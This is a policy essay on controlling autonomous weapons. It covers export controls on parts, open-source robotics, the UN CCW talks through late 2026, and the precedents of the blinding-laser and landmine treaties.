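In 1986 India's weather bureau installed an American supercomputer under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Frustrated by these conditions and by the cost of foreign machines, Indian institutes developed their own from commercial chips. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, which Goodman and colleagues describe as the first supercomputer from a developing country. More than 30 Param machines were soon running in India and other countries, including Russia, Germany and Canada.

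The restrictions on thermal cameras probably encouraged new Chinese suppliers in a similar way. In both cases the exporting country lost sales and some influence, because a buyer with a domestic supplier no longer needs the exporter's permission. India still depended partly on the West, however, because its computers contained Western chips.

New suppliers do not always emerge. GAO found that in 1998, six years after the Param appeared, India's computers were still slower and less reliable than the leading foreign ones. A markup is most likely to attract competitors where the technology is simple and the market is large. This is true of drone motors and frames, which Ukrainian firms now make, but battery cells need much larger factories.

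The formula also depends on the price falling at a constant rate. If the price stops falling, m is zero and the delay never ends, so the markup determines whether a buyer can afford the part at all. A control can also slow the fall in price, because lost exports reduce production and slow learning, which would keep the part expensive for civilian customers too.

American computer makers made a similar argument, warning that lost sales would leave them less money for research. They seem to have had little to lose by 2004, when China took only 3 percent of US exports of computers and components, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. A control on Chinese lidar would cost the lidar makers more if it covered a large share of their customers.

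Finally, making parts more expensive doesn't help if something other than price is stopping the buyer. Most of the armed groups in the previous section could afford small drones but lacked the skill or the need for autonomy. Higher prices could delay their use of autonomy only once they had the skill and the need.

### Are controls on ordinary parts futile?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that restricting general-purpose AI hardware or software to stop autonomous weapons is futile. Robots run small models on modest chips, while US controls target the large chips in data centres. Their example is the American V-BAT drone, whose autonomy software needs a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second. They compare this figure with the 2023 US export threshold of 4,800, which they conclude is 48 times higher.

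The real gap is smaller, because the legal measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. The drone's processor performs 8-bit operations, so it scores at most 800, a sixth of the threshold. If such processors improved by 49 percent a year, the rate at which data-centre chips' performance per dollar rose between 2023 and 2025, they would reach the threshold in about four and a half years. The government would then have to raise the threshold or start licensing ordinary robot parts, the same choice it faced with computers in the 1990s.

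Their conclusion still holds for today's drones. The processor in their example was made with a manufacturing process introduced in 2018, and they expected Chinese companies to be able to match it soon. They would rather protect military datasets and trained models, because they expect data quality to limit autonomous weapons more than hardware does. This fits the cost estimate for small buyers, who would save far more by getting finished software than by buying cheaper sensors.

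The case for narrow controls starts from the more modest goal of making technology harder for rivals to acquire. Goodman and colleagues valued controls partly for the cost, effort, delay and uncertainty they added. Even a control that some buyers evade can still do this if the product has few makers and no easy substitute. Engines for long-range drones, precise motion sensors and the cooled detectors in the best thermal cameras are much better candidates for control than phone cameras. China's recent rules cover some goods of this kind.

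Finished weapons are easier to control than parts because they have fewer makers, cost more and often need the maker's technicians. Supercomputer companies kept track of their machines largely through the staff who serviced them, and the seller of a large armed drone can do the same. Since armed groups are more likely to receive an autonomous weapon from a state than to build one, restraint by a few exporters could matter more than requiring export licences for lidar. Such restraint would not stop a patron such as Iran, which deliberately gives weapons to armed groups.

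Open-source robotics is harder to control because engineers publish code and designs for anyone to use. Ukrainian drone makers widely use open flight-control software, and the Islamic State used open-source tools too (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026, *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*). Unlike nuclear research and biology, robotics has no specific rules on publishing risky work.

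They want researchers to assess the risk before publishing, and to hold back or limit only the most dangerous material. They oppose closing the field, which depends on shared code for progress. A mature software package for flying drones would get more scrutiny than a theoretical paper or a surgical robot. The options include releasing work in stages, giving access only to trusted users, and publishing a version with fewer functions.

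Righetti and Boulanin may overstate the present danger when they write that homemade mobile weapons are within reach of "any motivated individual or group". That is close to true of piloted drones, but there is still no well-documented case of an armed group building one that picks its own targets. Their proposal is cheap compared with licensing millions of sensors, and it addresses the software that small buyers find hardest to develop. It has to take effect before the software is published, because once thousands of people have copied a program, the next user can get it for free.

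## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and the timing of a treaty

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, but its members have yet to agree on a binding rule. On 21 November 2026, the members gave the experts until 2028 to write an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A treaty can no longer keep the parts for these weapons scarce. It could still limit how armies use the weapons and who can buy them, because few armies seem to rely on them yet.

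### The talks from 2013 to 2026

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework to which members add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. It has five protocols, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, and the newest is from 2003. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

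| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Members agree to hold a first expert meeting |
| 2014–2016 | Three informal expert meetings |
| December 2016 | Fifth Review Conference creates the expert group |
| December 2021 | Sixth Review Conference extends the talks without starting negotiations |
| November 2023 | Members ask the group for "elements of an instrument" by 2026 |
| 4 September 2026 | The group adopts the elements by consensus |
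| 21 November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference asks it to write the instrument |

The early dates come from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 the ICRC and several campaign groups pushed for treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). The 2023 mandate required the experts to work "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so governments for and against a binding treaty could both accept the mandate.

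The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In March the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told reporters that states would realistically miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026). Belgium complained at that month's session that delegates risked deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organization that follows the talks.

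Many governments that want a treaty favour two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs armed conflict. The second would restrict the rest. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that states still disagree about which weapons and uses belong in which tier. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama have led the push for a binding protocol, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also wants binding rules.

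The United States prefers a voluntary document. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that states can revise such a document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. According to Jurist, it also holds that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that the countries with advanced technology had to take part.

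On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Support for a treaty was weaker than the vote suggests, because an instrument can be voluntary. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules.

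### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The conference began in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a draft mandate. It called for a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 negotiating days a year, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A clear majority backed the mandate early in the week, but by Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

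*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. On Friday afternoon the text still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that meant. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. The protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

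Løvold favours a treaty and reports some of this second-hand from a closed meeting. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final report does not identify which states objected to what, but Jurist also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) described Russia as dragging its feet on Friday evening.

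According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the final report requires the experts to examine how existing IHL applies, what would help states follow it, and whether it needs to be codified or developed. The experts must then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, brief the members that November, and report in 2028.

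| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 30 |
| Seven states | Protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| Adopted | Instrument, legal force open | 2028 | 20 |

So the experts have fewer days than any of the proposals would have given them. Their task has advanced, though, from elements of an instrument under the previous mandate to the instrument itself. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are fair. The experts also have to adopt their recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop a binding protocol in 2028 in the same way as in 2026.

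### Transfers and armed groups in the draft text

The December 2025 draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has one clause on supply, under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

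The condition makes this clause very narrow, because almost any weapon is lawful in some setting. A drone that can't tell a bus from an army truck might still be lawful in an empty desert. A government could therefore give such a drone to a militia that fights in cities and still comply with the clause.

The draft does not explicitly mention armed groups. It covers them indirectly, by recalling that IHL imposes obligations on every party to an armed conflict and by requiring states to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under their jurisdiction. The second duty does little about a militia abroad. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly expressed concern that autonomous weapons could spread to "unauthorized recipients and non‑State actors", but the draft contains no specific rule to address that concern.

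Later versions were weaker in other respects. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft of 7 July 2026 and a revision of 3 September, the day before adoption. The July draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions, and their order suggests that the supply clause was the last. That draft was already missing an earlier sentence that limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the sentence back because other targets can change status, as when a civilian bus carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

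By September, a ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had also been dropped, despite wide support. The adopted elements cover command, the scope of an operation, deactivation and bias in data, according to 日本時事新聞, whose summary includes no rule on transfers. These elements could still change, since the experts will use them as the basis for the instrument.

### Too early to know, too late to change

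In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British philosopher David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate. A new technology is easy to regulate, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people, firms or armies depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

Both sides of the dilemma have come up in the Geneva talks. The United States argues for a document that states can easily revise, because a rule written in 2026 may suit the weapons of 2035 badly. In den Bosch made the opposite point in March, warning that technology would overtake states that waited. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) goes further and describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast. That is true of older types such as the Harpy, but there is much less evidence that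 drones regularly choose their own targets.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. States can follow this advice in a binding treaty too, by adding a review every few years or writing rules about effects instead of hardware. For example, a ban on autonomous attacks on people would still apply when a new sensor arrived.

Besides uncertainty and reliance, the difficulty of inspection can also hinder a treaty. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point to two properties to explain why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look to catch a cheat. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated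 secrets an inspection would expose.

A treaty may still be verifiable if a technology has only one of these properties. If military use is easy to recognize, satellites or a brief visit may be enough, even when the technology is widespread. If military use is hard to recognize but the technology is confined to a few sites, states may tolerate thorough inspections there. When military use is hard to recognize and the technology is widespread, light inspections miss violations, and governments won't accept thorough ones because they reveal too much.

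Autonomous drones are close to the worst case for inspection. Suppose that a country owns a million drones and 1 percent of them carry forbidden targeting software. An inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But the inspector would have to read the code that guides the drones, which no army wants to show a rival. The inspection would also prove little about the following week, because the country can change the software at any time.

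A verified ban on autonomy itself therefore looks unrealistic. The theory applies less to agreements without inspections, and two of the most relevant precedents largely lack them.

### Blinding lasers, banned before wide use

By the early 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and several were developing lasers to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. A Chinese state company was advertising such a weapon for export in 1995. Sweden had raised the idea of a ban in the 1980s, and the ICRC and Human Rights Watch campaigned for it. The Pentagon dropped its opposition in September 1995. On 13 October the CCW's members adopted a protocol in Vienna, under the same consensus rule that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026.

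The protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It also forbids members to transfer them to any state or "non-State entity". The December 2025 draft has no such explicit rule on armed groups. The protocol does not ban rangefinders and other useful lasers, even though some of them can damage eyes, and it does not provide for inspections.

This ban has held up well. The United States, Russia and China are among the 111 states that had joined by May 2026, and no army is known to have used dedicated blinding weapons on any scale. It is the natural example for people who want early rules on autonomous weapons.

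The ban on blinding lasers may have succeeded because the weapons were of little use. An army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him, so generals gave up little by accepting the ban. Autonomy promises a much greater military advantage, particularly where jamming cuts the link to a pilot. If the ban succeeded because lasers were of little use, acting early on autonomous weapons would not bring the same result.

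The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons defines what it bans in a way that is easier to copy. Lasers were then widely built into other equipment and hard to tell apart, much as cameras and processors are now, so states banned the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, not lasers in general. They could also define a ban on autonomous weapons by purpose, and leave final-approach guidance and missile defences outside it.

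### Landmines, banned when they were everywhere

Anti-personnel mines were in many ways the opposite case. They cost about $3 to $30 each, more than 50 countries had produced them, and tens of millions lay in the ground. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only to tighten restrictions on them. That October Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW. They finished the text in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December.

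So the low price and enormous number of mines did not prevent a ban. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal trade has almost stopped, and about a dozen countries remain on the usual list of producers. Vaynman and Volpe's theory helps explain this. A factory-made mine has no civilian use and looks like a mine, so a member can't easily pass off its stockpile as something else.

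The ban has had less effect on armed groups, which cannot join the treaty. Many build their own mines, and in several recent years these improvised mines have killed or injured more people than factory-made ones. Geneva Call, a Swiss organization, has persuaded about 50 groups to sign pledges against mines, more than critics expected. However, the groups that sign are probably those that care most about their reputation.

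The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave, citing the threat from it. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Members can withdraw with six months' notice, but a member that is at war when the notice ends remains bound until the war is over.

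The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 did so because they expected to need mines against Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Mine prices had not fallen enough since 1997 to matter to a defence ministry. About 160 members remain, but the first to leave were the states with the most to fear from staying in. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put the same countries under the same pressure to leave.

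| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Landmines, 1997 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before any ban | Almost none | Very wide | Some older types, little proven use on small drones |
| Price | No mass market | About $3 to $30 | Hardware for a small drone under $500 |
| Can inspectors recognize the weapon? | Often not | Usually | Often not |
| United States, Russia and China | All joined | None joined | Two voted against talks, one abstained |
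| Members in 2026 | 111 | About 160 | No treaty |

Two cases can't establish a rule about timing, and these differ in much more than their dates. But they suggest that how much militaries rely on a weapon is a better guide than its price to when a treaty is still possible. The major powers accepted a ban on a weapon they hardly wanted but did not join a ban on one that was in their war plans. By that measure, there is still time for a treaty on autonomous weapons, though jamming in Ukraine is shortening it by making militaries rely on them more.

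The choice of forum also affects when a treaty would take effect. The laser protocol took almost three years from adoption to entry into force. If CCW members adopted a protocol in November 2028, the same interval would make it binding in about the second half of 2031. If they only agreed to start negotiating in 2028 and adopted a text at the next review conference in 2031, it would become binding in about 2034, after the central date for the $2,300 ground robot. The landmine treaty took 29 months from Canada's invitation to entry into force. If willing states began in early 2027 and moved as quickly, their treaty could be in force by mid-2029, but it would leave out several of the main producers. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, was already urging willing states to take that route in 2021, and Løvold now sees no other route.

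### Russell's case for acting before mass production

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the number of weapons matters more than whether anyone can build one. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, he accepts that nobody can stop the software from spreading or keep an armed group from making a few autonomous weapons at home. He argues that a few would not be very different from a few piloted drones, since either might raise the civilian casualties of a single atrocity from tens to hundreds. But remote assassination could become more of a problem, because autonomous weapons need no radio link that defenders could jam or trace.

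Russell fears attacks that use very large numbers of weapons. A group needs a pilot for each piloted drone, so its manpower limits the size of an attack. Autonomous weapons remove that limit. Russell expects special-purpose chips to allow weapons a few centimetres across, and calculates that a million of them would fit in a shipping container. He regards these as weapons of mass destruction and wants states to treat them that way.

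He therefore proposes that civilian makers of small drones check who their customers are, build in limits on where a drone can fly, and include a way to disable it. Intelligence services should look for people who accumulate parts or set up assembly lines. He cites as precedents the limits on how much uranium a person may hold and the checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons. He adds that none of this would help if armed groups could buy finished weapons, so he also wants a treaty that bans the development, manufacture and use of such weapons.

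The opposing view is that cheap parts have already closed this window. Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones a year in scattered workshops, so mass production no longer requires a large, visible factory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it futile to restrict general-purpose AI hardware, and the record of export controls on computers and thermal cameras partly supports them.

Russell's precedents are also easier cases than his own. Few people have an innocent reason to own much uranium, and chemical inspectors work from lists of particular substances, the most dangerous of which have few civilian uses. There is no similar way to tell a suspicious camera from an ordinary one. Limits on where drones can fly have also weakened. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped enforcing its own no-fly zones in the United States in January 2025 and now mostly warns pilots.

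But Ukraine is a poor model for an armed group. It has a state budget, hundreds of firms and allies that help pay. Even the Islamic State at its peak managed only about 100 drone bombings a month. A group that tried to buy parts for 100,000 drones would stand out far more than one that wanted parts for 100. So Russell is right that it is easier to limit how many weapons a group gets than to keep it from getting any, even if customer checks would catch only large or careless buyers.

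He probably overstates how much autonomy makes up for a group's shortage of people. Someone still has to assemble, charge, transport and launch every drone, and pilots were only part of the Islamic State's programme. The centimetre-sized weapons have not appeared, and their range will stay short because the energy batteries hold per kilogram is growing slowly. His argument is strongest for a state or state-backed group that has the organization and lacks only pilots.

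### What a treaty could still limit

Rules on use depend least on the price of parts. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the Ottawa treaty's definition of a mine. Combined with its proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature, this would leave the Harpy legal, because it attacks radars, so states that already own such weapons would lose little. The ban would forbid drones that search a street for people, the kind that indiscriminate attackers could develop most easily.

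Investigators would often struggle to prove a breach without flight records or witnesses. But a rule can affect what armies buy, train for and admit to even when breaches are hard to prove, as the laser protocol did without any inspections. Such a rule would probably have less effect on armed groups that already ignore the laws of war.

To control large-scale manufacture, a treaty could require members to report military production of autonomous weapons and to make their drone industries check the customers who place bulk orders. Members could adopt the customer checks without agreeing on a ban. China's participation would matter most, since most small drones and many of their parts come from there. Factory inspections would face the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

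Finished weapons and their sale are the most promising target for a treaty, because they are easier to control than parts and the armed groups with the most capable drones got them from states. Like the laser protocol, a treaty could forbid transfers to any non-state entity. This rule would be clearer than the December 2025 clause, and no one would first have to judge whether a weapon can ever be lawful. Turkey's Kargu-2 reached Libya despite an embargo, and the treaty would bind suppliers like Turkey if they joined.

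Iran would be difficult to bring into a treaty. It is not a member of the CCW, has armed the Houthis and Hezbollah despite UN embargoes, and would have little reason to sign. A ban on transfers would not end the trade, but it would give other states firmer legal grounds to seize shipments, as the US Navy did with the 358 missiles, and to penalize suppliers.
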